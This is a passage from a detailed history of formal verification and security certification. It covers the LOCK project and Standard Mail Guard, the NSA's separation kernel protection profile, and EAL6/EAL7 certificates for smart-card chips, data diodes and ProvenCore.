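| Formal specifications | 21,635 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Matching specification to code | 9,217 | 18% | 2.0 |
| Formal proofs | 6,729 | 25% | 3.7 |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 27,395 | 11% | 0.4 |

The three formal activities together found 68 percent of these flaws (25 + 18 + 25) with 47 percent of the hours. Proof found the most flaws per hour, but it required writing the formal specifications first. Specification and proof together found 1.8 percent of the flaws per 1,000 hours, more than four times the rate for testing.

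That comparison is unfair to the testers, who spent much of their time on faults that the table does not count. LOCK was a research project at first, and its managers gave formal work priority over testing. The team never systematically tested every possible access among a set of security levels. When staff later ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws in the multilevel security mechanisms. The 68 percent is therefore a share of only the flaws that people found. Better testing would probably have lowered it, and more matching of specification to code might have raised it. Smith gives only percentages for LOCK, so the number of flaws is also unclear.

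Formal work found some of these flaws late. The project could not hire enough mathematicians to finish the formal models before programming began, and its managers feared that long delays would lead to cancellation. The mathematicians therefore worked alongside the programmers and finished the proofs after system testing had started. The flaws they found at that stage were in the requirements or the design, which made them harder to fix than those the testers found, but they did not seriously disrupt the project.

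Roger Schell, who had helped write the Orange Book, disputed the LOCK statistics. Smith (2013) reports in *TCSEC*, the notes for a conference talk, that Schell found the statistics completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably Blacker, and concluded that LOCK had not followed the A1 process correctly. Schell had no documents to support this, and Smith replied that peer-reviewed papers on LOCK contradicted it. Without similar records from Blacker, it is hard to know whether LOCK was typical.

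The two men also disagreed over Schell's claim that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), a post on Smith's website, disputes this by citing a remark by Earl Boebert, LOCK's technical director, that Blacker had passed its A1 evaluation but was not safe to deploy. The post acknowledges that this is hearsay.

### The Standard Mail Guard

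By the time the LOCK work ended, military offices were replacing shared computers with networked PCs. They generally ran a separate network for each classification level and carried disks between them. LOCK had become, in Smith's words, "a solution looking for a problem". Secure Computing found a use for it in e-mail and spent two years and about $9 million turning it into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes messages between a Secret network and an unclassified one.

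*Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith 1994) explains how the guard works. Ordinary mail software receives a message on one network and puts it in a queue. A separate program applies the site's chosen filters, which may check the sender's address, a classification label in the text or a digital signature. If the message passes, the program hands it to a second copy of the mail software on the other network. A LOCK mechanism called type enforcement specifies which programs may use which kinds of data. It prevents either copy of the mail software from reading messages across the boundary, so a bug in that software cannot let a message skip the filters.

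According to Smith (1994), the formal work showed that the guard would release a message if and only if the filters accepted it. It did not show whether the filters were adequate. For example, a filter that looks for the label "unclassified" will pass a secret that someone has mislabelled. The formal work also did not cover availability, performance or the off-the-shelf mail software.

Smith's 2001 account is less favourable to the first release. Like a print spooler, the guard's software needed permission to bypass the multilevel rules. The formal policy exempted that software and left its validation to another, unspecified process. Smith thought this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases, when the team extended the policy to cover how the guard was supposed to work.

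The guard's flaw records cover faults of every kind. Staff found 1,531 while developing the first release, of which about 300 came from LOCK. None of those 300 concerned multilevel security. A closer study of one 90-day period produced these figures:

- Developers, testers and the formal assurance team found about 205 flaws between them.
- The formal assurance team found 39 of these, or 19 percent.
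- Only 24 flaws, or 12 percent, involved multilevel security and so were of the kind the formal work could be expected to catch. Smith gives this share as 14 percent in his abstract, but his table and text support 12 percent.

So at least 15 of the 39 flaws the assurance team found must have been of other kinds, which the team had not been assigned to look for.

The low figures for the guard are compatible with the 68 percent for LOCK, because the LOCK figure counts only multilevel security flaws, the kind formal work was meant to find. Formal specification and proof were good at finding these on both projects, with 50 percent found on LOCK and 51 percent on the guard. Matching the specification to the code found another 18 percent on LOCK. But only 24 of the 205 flaws that staff found in the guard during the study were multilevel security flaws, so formal specification and proof found about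 12 flaws, or 6 percent of the total.

Those other flaws mattered to users. Smith says LOCK, despite its proofs, was too unreliable for serious use. About half the effort of turning it into the guard went into reliability and performance, and much of the rest went into testing. The acceptance tests alone took more than 500 hours to run. The finished guard could operate under load for weeks without crashing.

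During the 90-day study, formal assurance took between a third and a half as much effort as testing but found only a fifth of the flaws, so Smith considers it less productive per hour. But in a count of flaws, a leak of military secrets weighs the same as a minor malfunction. Smith acknowledges that nobody knows whether testing alone would have found all the significant security flaws, or how many of the flaws found by formal methods it would have missed.

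### Why LOCK never received an A1 rating

LOCK met most of the A1 requirements. Its main technical gap was that the team had not finished matching the specification to the code. Government reviewers had examined its documents throughout the project, but the evaluators assigned to rate it could still have demanded expensive revisions or rejected parts of the design. Secure Computing was a new and struggling company and could not afford that risk. Smith recalled in 2013 that the team had expected the National Security Agency to pay for the evaluation because LOCK was the agency's own project, but that the agency was not prepared to do so. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

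Secure Computing gave the specifications and analyses directly to customers instead of obtaining an A1 certificate. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the individual sites used them as evidence, along with extensive third-party testing, when deciding whether the guard could handle classified information.

According to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, the military deployed "a couple dozen" of the systems in command centres. The $32 million spent on LOCK and the guard works out to more than $1 million per system. Type enforcement reached many more users through Secure Computing's Sidewinder firewall and the SELinux security extensions to Linux. Smith complains that the National Security Agency abandoned formal assurance when it turned to SELinux.

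## The NSA's separation kernel profile and its withdrawal

In 2003 the National Security Agency (NSA) began drafting requirements for a trusted system much simpler than LOCK or the VAX kernel. It published them in 2007 as a Common Criteria protection profile for separation kernels. The profile, often called the SKPP, required formal proof. Green Hills Software, a Californian vendor of operating systems for embedded computers, including those in aircraft, earned certificates under it in 2008 and 2011. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011.

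### What a separation kernel enforces

A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions and blocks all flows of information between them except those the system's designer has allowed. John Rushby introduced the idea in 1981, according to *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* (Nguyen, Levin and Irvine, 2006). Each partition has its own share of memory, devices and processor time, and its programs run as if they had the machine to themselves.

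Suppose an aircraft computer has two partitions. Partition A is Secret and holds a mission planner, a map display and a flight plan. Partition B is unclassified and holds a radio program and a weather file. The planner needs the weather, so the designer writes two rules into the configuration data that the kernel loads when it starts:

- **Partition rule:** programs in A may read from B.
- **Program rule:** the planner may read the weather file.

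The profile's first public draft, in July 2004, allowed a flow only if a partition rule and a program rule both permitted it. The planner could therefore read the weather file, but the map display could not, because no program rule allowed it to. The radio program could not read the flight plan, because no partition rule let B read from A. If the designer mistakenly added a program rule that let the planner write to the weather file, the kernel would still block the write, because no partition rule let A write to B.

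The kernel must also limit timing channels between partitions. It can give each partition fixed time slots, whether or not the partition has work to do, so that a Trojan horse in the planner cannot signal to the radio program by taking more processor time.

This division was supposed to keep proof affordable. Traditional security kernels performed all the trusted functions of an operating system, while a separation kernel does little more than keep partitions apart. Green Hills' kernel, for example, had no file system, command prompt or user log-ins. File managers, device drivers and mail guards run in partitions, and evaluators can examine each one separately. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if the configuration also stays fixed while the system runs, the kernel can be small and simple enough for the strictest evaluation. A vendor could then sell the same proved kernel for many systems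 and change only the configuration data, much as Schell had hoped to reuse GEMSOS.

The configuration itself remains unproved. The Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), the final text of the profile, leaves the designers of the larger system to judge whether the configuration and its rules express the right policy. If a designer wrote rules that let the radio program read the flight plan, a certified kernel would apply those rules and leak the plan.

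### Four years of drafting

The NSA assigned the drafting to a small team from MITRE and the Naval Postgraduate School. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes the process from the team's point of view. The team started from an unpublished draft by members of an industry forum, and its security policy stayed the same for two years before changing three times between August and October 2006.

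The August version let a system use partition rules, program rules or both, because some vendors wanted to separate them. In September the NSA told the team to let program rules override partition rules, so that the profile would resemble the access controls in other operating systems. The team objected that this precedence was arbitrary and that a protection profile should not dictate how vendors build their products. Under the compromise in the final version, if a system uses only the program-rule policy, a program rule overrides the partition rule, and the partition rule applies wherever there is no program rule.

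In the aircraft example, that setting would allow the map display to read the weather file. It would also allow the planner to write Secret data into it if the designer added the mistaken program rule. Levin and colleagues describe the final policy as more complicated and less restrictive than the original, and suggest that vendors use the original as their default. As with McLean's System Z, a proof that a system met either version would not have shown whether the policy was good.

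The team built the assurance requirements by taking the EAL6 package, adding parts of EAL7, and writing new requirements for matters the Common Criteria did not cover. The result included:

- a formal model of the security policy, as at EAL6
- a formal functional specification that the developer had to relate to the policy model, whereas EAL6 accepts a semi-formal one
- functional testing down to the level of the source code, which the Common Criteria then required only at EAL7
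- the complete source code, with the tools for turning it into the finished program
- evidence about the hardware, the start-up process, delivery to the customer and the tool for writing configuration data
- penetration testing by the NSA itself

The profile allowed a semi-formal high-level design, so it was less strict than EAL7 in this respect. As at class A1, the required proof covered the policy and the specification but not the program code. Green Hills Software (2008) listed "formal correspondence between design and implementation" among the requirements, but a semi-formal design does not provide the basis for a complete mathematical proof of that correspondence.

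### The evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B

Green Hills submitted its INTEGRITY-178B operating system for evaluation in April 2005, two years before the profile was final. It hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an accredited laboratory. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA-managed body that runs the US Common Criteria scheme, accepted the evaluation plan that August, according to Green Hills Software (2005).

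Green Hills Software had two advantages over an ordinary applicant. It already had extensive test evidence from certifying the product for aircraft at Level A of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and it had help with the formal work. The company announced in April 2005 that Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, was doing this work under a contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The F-35 and F/A-22 fighter programmes and an unmanned combat aircraft programme contributed money. Green Hills therefore did not have to pay for all of the proof work, so its willingness to seek certification is weak evidence that a vendor could recover the full cost from sales.

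SAIC finished its part in April 2008, and NSA staff completed their penetration tests in August. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) is dated 1 September, about three years and five months after the evaluation began. Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) reported that no operating system had reached this level in the US scheme before. SAIC had to devise much of the method during the evaluation, because many of the profile's requirements had no official guidance. The developer's automated tests covered every instruction and every branch, so the laboratory added few tests of its own.

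According to Green Hills, the formal evidence consisted of a mathematical specification of the kernel's security policy and architecture, with proofs that they would result in a secure system. The certificates applied to very specific combinations of software and hardware:

| Date | Software version | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | Compact PCI card CPN 944-2021-021 with a PowerPC 750CXe processor |
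| July 2009 (maintenance update) | IN-ISP448-0100-SK_LMFWPCD2_Rel | F-35 processor board 437140-007 with a PowerPC 7448 processor |
| January 2011 | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel | Same card and processor as in 2008 |

The 2009 entry comes from sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, which lists it as the only maintenance update to the first certificate. NIAP's 2008 and 2011 reports do not state the cost of the evaluations or the proofs.

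Those two reports give different security assumptions for the same card. In 2008 NIAP wrote that the card drew power from the computer's PCI bus but did not otherwise depend on the bus or its other devices for security. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) warned that it might be necessary to trust some of those devices because of how the PCI hardware worked. A device on such a bus can often read and write memory without going through the processor, which would bypass the kernel's partitions. NIAP did not explain the change. Anyone who had relied on the first report could have connected an untrusted device to a certified system.

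The 2011 report also warned about the processor's level 2 cache, a store of recently used data that speeds up memory access. Programs that share a cache can signal to each other by changing how quickly it responds. The evaluated system had this cache switched off, but NIAP expected customers to want it on for better performance. Customers who switched it on would be running a configuration that nobody had evaluated, which could seriously affect security.

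The certificate's assurance level was open to dispute. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) lists it as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". High robustness is a US government term that covers both the strength of a product's protections and the assurance that they work. But NIAP's validation reports state that the product does not technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile replaced many standard requirements with its own. Kleidermacher of Green Hills told VITA Technologies that "EAL6 augmented and extended" would be more accurate but was too long. He also said that some people considered the profile harder than EAL7.

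When the profile's drafters asked NIAP about the contradiction, NIAP answered in December 2008 that the product's security target "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". Levin and colleagues were not satisfied, because nobody had published criteria for converting the new requirements into an EAL. The label fairly indicates how strict the evaluation was, but the product did not meet EAL6 as the Common Criteria defined it.

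No vendor other than Green Hills appears to have completed an evaluation. When Green Hills announced its second certificate in New Electronics, it said rivals were still only promising certification or calling their products "certifiable". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but SYSGO, a German competitor, named no other certified product when it criticised the profile years later.

### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

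In its withdrawal notice, the NSA said its work on existing evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". For details, it referred readers to an e-mail to the affected vendors, a set of questions and answers, and the paper "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations". The notice did not report any flaw in the proofs or the certified product.

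INTEGRITY-178B illustrates the maintenance problem. To certify a newer version on the same card, Green Hills went through another evaluation and another round of NSA penetration testing. The second certificate came more than two years after the first. Such delays may be tolerable for a military aircraft, whose computers stay in service for many years, but an office PC could be obsolete before its kernel was certified.

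The Information Assurance Directorate had anticipated some of these difficulties in the profile. Naming one exact model of hardware made evaluation simpler, but manufacturers might stop selling that model. A general specification could accommodate newer hardware, but it made evaluation more complex and required more checking by customers. The Directorate also warned that the required evidence would be harder to produce for machines with several processors.

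Commodity processors have other features that a kernel's proof may not cover. A respondent to a later European survey pointed out that many of these processors run software with more privileges than the separation kernel. The kernel's security depends on this software, which the kernel's developer usually cannot inspect.

The NSA's objection was strongest for workstations, a use that the profile's evaluators had not recommended. NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) called the profile a very good set of requirements for particular types of high-assurance applications, but said it was not intended for general-purpose operating systems, which could run on top of a separation kernel. The difficulties on workstations are therefore weaker evidence against requiring proof for a small kernel on fixed hardware.

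Aviation Today reports that the NSA still considered separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" in 2011 and advised developers to keep consulting the profile. But the agency would no longer support certifying operating systems in general. It intended to examine the evidence for a complete system in its setting, because a sound kernel does not make the rest of the system secure. The profile had already stated that conformance alone was not enough to protect national security information.

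The United States was also retiring profiles that did not require formal proof. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* shows that its profiles for antivirus programs and authorisation servers, both rated only EAL2+, left the active list in 2011. The cost of formal methods cannot explain those withdrawals, so the separation kernel profile was probably withdrawn as part of a wider change in policy as well as because of its own problems.

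### Two vendors' readings

Nine years after the withdrawal, Green Hills and SYSGO gave Aviation Today opposite accounts of its significance. SYSGO sells PikeOS, a separation kernel that competes with INTEGRITY-178B.

Markus Jastroch of SYSGO said NIAP had concluded that a protection profile was inadequate at EAL5 and above, because security at those levels depends heavily on where customers use a product. He added that nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, so any vulnerabilities found later remained uncorrected in the certified versions. SYSGO regularly renews its own certificates in Germany, so it benefits if buyers value a recent certificate more than an old one with a high assurance level.

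Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills conceded that Jastroch's statement about uncorrected vulnerabilities was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. Green Hills gives customers updated software and security evidence prepared to the profile's standard. He also said that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178. Green Hills is the only vendor known to have met the withdrawn profile, so it benefits if buyers continue to treat the profile as the best standard. The company's *Security-Critical Overview* still promotes the product under the heading "EAL 6+ High Robustness".

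Both men agreed that the certified versions had not been maintained. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the first certificate as archived in July 2012 and the second as expired in November 2014. Green Hills may have had little choice, because NIAP decides whether a product is eligible for maintenance against a withdrawn profile, according to the guidance summarised in Corsec's *Common Criteria Updates*.

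Neither argument shows whether the kernel is secure today. Jastroch did not identify an actual vulnerability. The empty catalogue is weak evidence in Green Hills' favour, but like Schell's claim about kernels that never needed a patch, it may only reflect how few outsiders can examine the product.

### What replaced the profile

In October 2007 NIAP still accepted products that met US profiles for basic, medium or high robustness, as well as products at EAL4 or above, and it kept that policy for the 2009 financial year. US certificates have since moved away from EALs. *common criteria certificates*, a list from the testing company atsec, has "PP", for protection profile, in the US entries for Apple's operating systems in 2023 and 2024, where other countries' entries often have an EAL. A product either meets the profile or fails, and the certificate does not place it on the seven-level EAL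 scale.

NIAP's current US profile for operating systems covers a much larger product than a separation kernel, including the kernel, its drivers, shared software libraries and some applications. The separation kernel profile was meant to keep most such software outside the part that needed proof. For classified communications, the NSA now runs a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, which builds complete systems from commercial products that NIAP has validated.

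Separation kernel vendors supply assurance in other ways. Green Hills provides evidence for each customer's programme, as Secure Computing did with the Standard Mail Guard. Aviation Today cites a US Navy combat training system that uses INTEGRITY-178 and handles data from unclassified to Top Secret. Other vendors seek European certificates. The atsec list includes a 2023 certificate for PikeOS and a 2024 German certificate at EAL5+ for PR/SM, the software that partitions IBM mainframes. The German scheme thus continued to give EAL ratings to this type of product after the United States stopped.

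certMILS, a European Union research project whose partners included SYSGO, drafted a replacement profile. The draft had a basic set of requirements and optional modules, partly to accommodate simpler systems. *Report on PP interoperability*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, describes a consultation on the draft in late 2018. The project received replies from twelve people after approaching certification bodies, about 40 industry contacts and several mailing lists, including one for seL4, a kernel with formally verified code.

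The respondents generally agreed that separation kernels needed a profile, but not on how strict it should be. Of the eight who said which levels they needed, three named only EAL3 or EAL4, and the other five included EAL6 or EAL7. One respondent wanted the profile to concentrate on resistance to attack and avoid "unnecessary red tape", while another thought the likely government customers would need a high EAL. The sample was small and included at least four kernel developers, so it is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for. The answers suggest that, seven years after the NSA gave up its own profile, some specialists still wanted certification at levels that require proof.

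## Common Criteria levels EAL6 and EAL7 in use

While the United States moved away from assurance levels, France, Germany and the Netherlands kept certifying products at the levels that require proof. In July 2025, Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* contained 1,794 active certificates. Of these, 168 (9 percent) were at EAL6 or EAL6+ and five (0.3 percent) were at EAL7 or EAL7+. Those three countries had issued all 173. The table combines the plus and plain versions of each level.

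| Level | France | Germany | Netherlands | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | 96 | 85 | 123 | 79 | 383 |
| EAL5 | 210 | 19 | 98 | 19 | 346 |
| EAL6 | 69 | 56 | 43 | 0 | 168 |
| EAL7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The remaining 892 certificates, including all 186 from the United States, had a lower level or none. Vendors do pursue EAL6, despite the common claim that nobody pursues the top levels, but almost none pursue EAL7.

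EAL6 has also become more common. According to *CC Statistics 2024*, a survey by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, 49 products received EAL6 certificates in 2024, or 13 percent of that year's total. jtsec had counted 27 in 2019, when no product reached EAL7. For 2024, jtsec also found one Dutch EAL7 certificate missing from the official table, perhaps because jtsec also searches the websites of national certification bodies. Neither count is complete, because the Dutch body withheld all details of three other certificates.

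More recent totals show no sudden change in the market. The sec-certs data set held 6,788 active and archived certificates in August 2026, compared with 6,313 on the official list a year earlier. Smart cards, their chips and related devices are still the largest category, about a third of all certificates ever issued, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*.

### Smart-card chips

Most EAL6 certificates seem to be for the chips in bank cards, passports and phones, or for software built into those chips. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), a snapshot of the official list, lists chips from Samsung and STMicroelectronics and a smart-card platform from NXP at EAL6+. The official statistics do not break down levels by product type, but if all 168 EAL6 certificates were for smart-card products, they would make up about a quarter of the 708 active certificates in that category.

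These chips store secret keys that whoever holds the chip may want to extract. A thief can open a stolen card, measure its power use or disturb it while it is running. A chip therefore needs protection against physical attacks as well as malicious software.

Samsung's S3D350A chip family, certified in France at EAL6+ in May 2024, is a typical case. The plus stands for a fuller summary of how the chip's architecture meets its security requirements, which adds documentation but no proof. EAL6 itself required Samsung to formally model only the security policies it selected. The rest of the evidence came from semi-formal design documents and testing.

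The grade does not tell a buyer which policies the maker modelled. The security target has to name them. Suppose a maker chooses the rule that keeps a payment program and a travel pass apart on the same card:

*A program may read a block of memory only if it owns that block.*

The model would list the blocks, their owners and the operations that can change either, such as loading or deleting a program. The proof would show that no sequence of these operations lets the travel pass read the payment key. A thief might instead fire a laser at the circuit that compares the program with the block's owner, making it give the wrong answer. The model does not include laser attacks, so the theorem would still be correct even if the thief read the key this way. Only the laboratory's attacks on a real chip could show whether its defences worked. Attack testing can also miss flaws, as it did with ROCA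 and EUCLEAK, two weaknesses that researchers found in certified chips.

A vendor can get the same attack testing as EAL6 without the proof by adding AVA_VAN.5, the strictest vulnerability analysis in the standard, to a lower level. In the same month as the S3D350A certificate, Samsung obtained EAL5+ certificates with AVA_VAN.5 for four other chips or chip families. A buyer who cares mainly about resistance to attack may see little difference between these and the EAL6+ products.

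NXP went further with the NCJ38A0, a chip for cars that France certified in April 2024. In version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, ten requirements are either stricter at EAL6 than at EAL5 or new at EAL6. The chip met eight of them, but its grade remained EAL5+ because NXP left out the formal policy model and the strictest rule on test coverage. NXP may have had reasons specific to that product, but the certificate shows that a vendor can meet nearly all of EAL6's requirements without a formal policy model.

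### Who pays for EAL6

The company that applies for a certificate, usually the manufacturer, pays the laboratory and hopes to recover the cost from customers such as banks, phone makers and governments. jtsec's figures for 2024 reflect these markets. The protection profile for security chips was the most popular, with 80 certified products, and the one for electronic travel documents had 19.

Governments may accept a grade below EAL6 for a finished passport or identity card. Spain's electronic passport received EAL4+ in April 2024. In May 2026 the French scheme gave EAL5+ to several versions of a travel-document program, including two for French identity cards, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*. The chip that runs such a program can have a higher grade than the program.

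A chip maker has a good reason to seek a higher assurance level than its customers do. One chip can go into many different cards and passports, and the evaluators of those products can rely on the chip's certificate instead of examining the hardware again. This lets the maker spread the cost of a formal model over a very large number of sales. Schell had hoped for this kind of reuse with GEMSOS, but it lacked the mass market that chip makers had.

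The European recognition agreement also favoured chips by making an exception for smart cards above EAL4. Germany could recognise a French EAL6+ certificate for a chip in full, but would treat one for an operating system as EAL4. Worldwide recognition has shrunk since September 2014 and now generally stops at EAL2.

Fox Crypto's data diode, a one-way network device from the Netherlands, is an example of a product outside the favoured categories. The Dutch scheme has certified it at EAL7+, but the official list also includes a separate Singaporean certificate for the same model numbers, issued in 2020 at EAL4+. The worldwide rules required Singapore to treat the Dutch certificate only as equivalent to EAL2.

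A US agency also would not accept foreign certificates at EAL5 or above, according to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a university lecture Young gave before the 2014 change.

The rules probably explain only part of EAL6's popularity among chip makers. Chips also have limited functions, and their makers can afford specialist staff. But an operating system vendor considering EAL6 faces a harder evaluation and gets less international recognition for passing it.

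### The change to EUCC

The European Union has replaced its national certification schemes with a single one, EUCC, whose evaluations still use the Common Criteria. The EU adopted the scheme in 2024 and put it into operation in February 2025. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

EUCC sorts certificates into two legal categories. According to *Common Criteria in 2026*, an article from the testing company QIMA, "Substantial" corresponds to EAL1 to EAL3 and "High" to EAL4 to EAL7. Products in either category are also presumed to comply with requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A vendor can thus reach the top category at EAL4, without a formal model. Customers may still ask for EAL6, but the category gives vendors no reason to seek it.

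The new scheme also lets private companies issue certificates. One of them, atsec, may certify products up to EAL5, so a vendor seeking EAL6 would have to go to another body.

A 2025 EU regulation could make certificates less specific. It allows a certification body to decide case by case whether to certify a whole product series, in which the products offer similar security functions but may differ in design, hardware or software. Certifying them together could reduce the repeated work that contributed to the NSA's loss of interest in separation kernels. For a product with a formal model, though, someone would have to show that the proof still applied to each variant.

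It is too early to say how EUCC will affect the number of high-level certificates. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), an announcement of a September conference talk, describes 2026 as the first opportunity to assess the scheme's impact.

### Data diodes at EAL7

Two of the five EAL7 certificates in the July 2025 count belong to data diodes. A data diode connects two networks so that information can travel only one way. A military office can use one to bring e-mail and software updates into a secret network without letting secrets out. A power station can use one in the other direction, to send readings to an outside monitoring centre while preventing anyone there from interfering with the plant.

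An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a light source and a light detector at each end. Fox Crypto's diode receives light from the sending network and turns it into an electrical signal that drives a light source facing the receiving network. It has no working detector on the receiving side. The diode made by the Danish company Arbit has a detector facing the sending network but no light source there, so it cannot send light back.

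#### How narrow the certificates are

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a box with three ports and no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory. Nobody can change its function after manufacture. Arbit's product is smaller, a plug-in module measuring 56.5 × 13.4 × 8.5 mm (Arbit, 2026). It has no settings and produces no error messages. BSI, the German certification body, reports that "no logical behaviour is implemented" (BSI, 2026).

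The policies are equally small. Arbit (2025) lists the four possible flows between the module's two ports:

- From input to output: allowed
- From input back to input: allowed
- From output back to output: allowed
- From output to input: forbidden

A formal model of a data diode's policy needs only two ports and one forbidden direction of flow, whereas the Bell-LaPadula model had to represent users, clearances and open files. Diode makers still had to produce all the formal documents for EAL7, but they had very little behaviour to describe in them.

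Arbit also states that the policy does not guarantee the delivery of incoming data, so a diode that transmitted nothing would satisfy it. A working diode does not interpret the data it carries, so it passes harmful files too. A virus could enter the secret network by e-mail, although it could not send anything back through the diode.

Arbit's customers need a server on each side to transfer files. The certified product does not include these servers or their software. Arbit says its certificate applies to the hardware platform, although the company also develops software for use with it.

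#### What the buyer has to guarantee

Fox Crypto's certificate depends on three main assumptions about the customer's site:

- The two networks have no other connection, apart from further diodes facing the same way.
- The site stores and protects the diode according to the stricter of the two networks' rules.
- Nobody on the receiving network can control the diode's power supply.

The last assumption rules out a covert channel. If a program on the receiving side could switch the diode off and on, it could make the signal on the sending side disappear and return in a pattern that leaks a secret. The proof of the one-way rule would not exclude this, because the power supply is outside the diode.

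Arbit requires a trained installer, physical protection and a power supply within 5 percent of 3.3 volts. Its staff deliver the module in person. These conditions may be reasonable for an intelligence agency, but an ordinary office would struggle to meet them.

#### How evaluators tested the diodes

*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) reports that the evaluators spent all ten days of testing on perturbation attacks, which disturb a device to make it misbehave. They also measured how much of a signal from the receiving side could leak into the power connections. Because the policy was so simple, the main uncertainty was whether the physical device behaved as designed.

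Arbit's first evaluation, which ended in 2021, was the first at EAL7+ in Germany. Arbit says that the laboratory and BSI had to work out during the project how to conduct such an evaluation, including how to examine the formal specification. This confirms the gap in official guidance that Barrat-Gély and colleagues found in 2013. Arbit's component had no software, so a vendor with a complex program would have had even more to negotiate. Arbit also relied on an outside firm, Confiware, for help with the formal models.

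BSI renewed the certificate on 19 February 2026, less than two weeks before the deadline for national schemes. The renewal reused some results from the first evaluation, and the hardware was still version 1.00. The new certificate lasts until February 2031. Because attack methods improve, BSI recommends more frequent reassessment, for example every year, for users who need current results. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) makes the more general point that a certificate does not establish that a product is secure today. A diode is more likely than most products to stay secure after its evaluation, since it has no software to update.

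TrustCB's *Certificate* for the Fox diode now names Sentyron as the developer. sec-certs still listed the certificate as active in August 2026, with an expiry date in September 2028.

#### Who needs an EAL7 diode

Defence customers provide much of the demand. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* (2026) permits Arbit's product in systems with information classified up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. The service attached the EAL7 certification report to its decision.

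Most makers of similar equipment have chosen a lower level. The official list of June 2024 contains at least ten other products sold as data diodes or one-way gateways. Eight had EAL4+, one had EAL2 and one had EAL1. Five of the eight at EAL4+ had added AVA_VAN.5, the same level of vulnerability analysis as at EAL7, so they underwent thorough attack testing but without the formal models.

A data diode is unusually easy to verify formally because its purpose fits in a sentence and its design hardly changes. Some of its customers also protect state secrets. If most vendors in this market still do not find EAL7 worthwhile, technical difficulty cannot be the only reason that the level is rare. The two successful products show that a company can meet the requirement and keep its certificate current for years when the product is simple enough.

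### Software with EAL7 evidence

#### ProvenCore

ProvenCore is a small operating system from the French company ProvenRun. Device makers can use it as a trusted execution environment, a protected system that runs beside the main operating system and handles sensitive tasks. ProvenRun announced an EAL7 certificate for the version that runs on Arm's Cortex-A processors and said it was the first for any operating system or trusted execution environment. According to ProvenRun, the next most secure trusted execution environment for mobile devices had reached only EAL2+.

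ProvenRun says that it proved the system down to the generated code and that the proof covers the whole trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that the system's security depends on. If so, it went considerably beyond EAL7, which does not require a code proof.

The EAL7 certificate is still narrow. The announcement concerns only the version of ProvenCore for Arm's Cortex-A processors, although ProvenRun also offers versions for Arm's Cortex-M processors and for RISC-V, a different processor design. The certificate does not extend to a phone or car that contains ProvenCore, or to the security services that customers write to run on it. A mistake in one of these services could expose data even if the operating system worked perfectly.

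ProvenRun says its proved code leaves "almost no attack surface to hackers" and promises customers painless certification at the lowest possible cost. These are a vendor's claims, and the announcement gives no figures for flaws, working hours or fees. Even so, ProvenCore is better evidence than the diodes are that engineers can meet the EAL7 requirements for software.

#### Gemalto's Java Card

Quang-Huy Nguyen of Gemalto, a smart-card maker, announced that a commercial Java Card product had completed an evaluation under the French scheme with EAL7 components, which is less than a full EAL7 certificate. Java Card is a version of Java for small devices that lets one card run several small programs, called applets.

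The Common Criteria divide their requirements into classes, such as development, testing and vulnerability assessment. Gemalto's product met the EAL7 requirements for development only, so its certificate as a whole was not at EAL7. The development class covers the specification, the design and the formal policy model, so it contains the mathematical part of EAL7.

Gemalto's team used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the card would safely run any applet that had passed bytecode verification. Bytecode verification automatically checks an applet's code for illegal operations, such as treating an ordinary number as a memory address. The proof does not cover applets that skip this check, nor does it show that an applet does its job properly. For example, a payment applet that accepted every PIN could pass bytecode verification and run exactly as written.

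This result applies to every verified applet, including those written later, so it covers more than a proof about a single program would. Gemalto could prove it because the rules for safe execution are the same for all applets. The proof doesn't cover what each applet should achieve, which varies by customer and was left to the developers.

### Fees and duration

No public figure exists for the cost of an evaluation at EAL6 or EAL7. The nearest general estimates, from Young's lecture, cover lower levels in the United States and are more than a decade old:

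| Level | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

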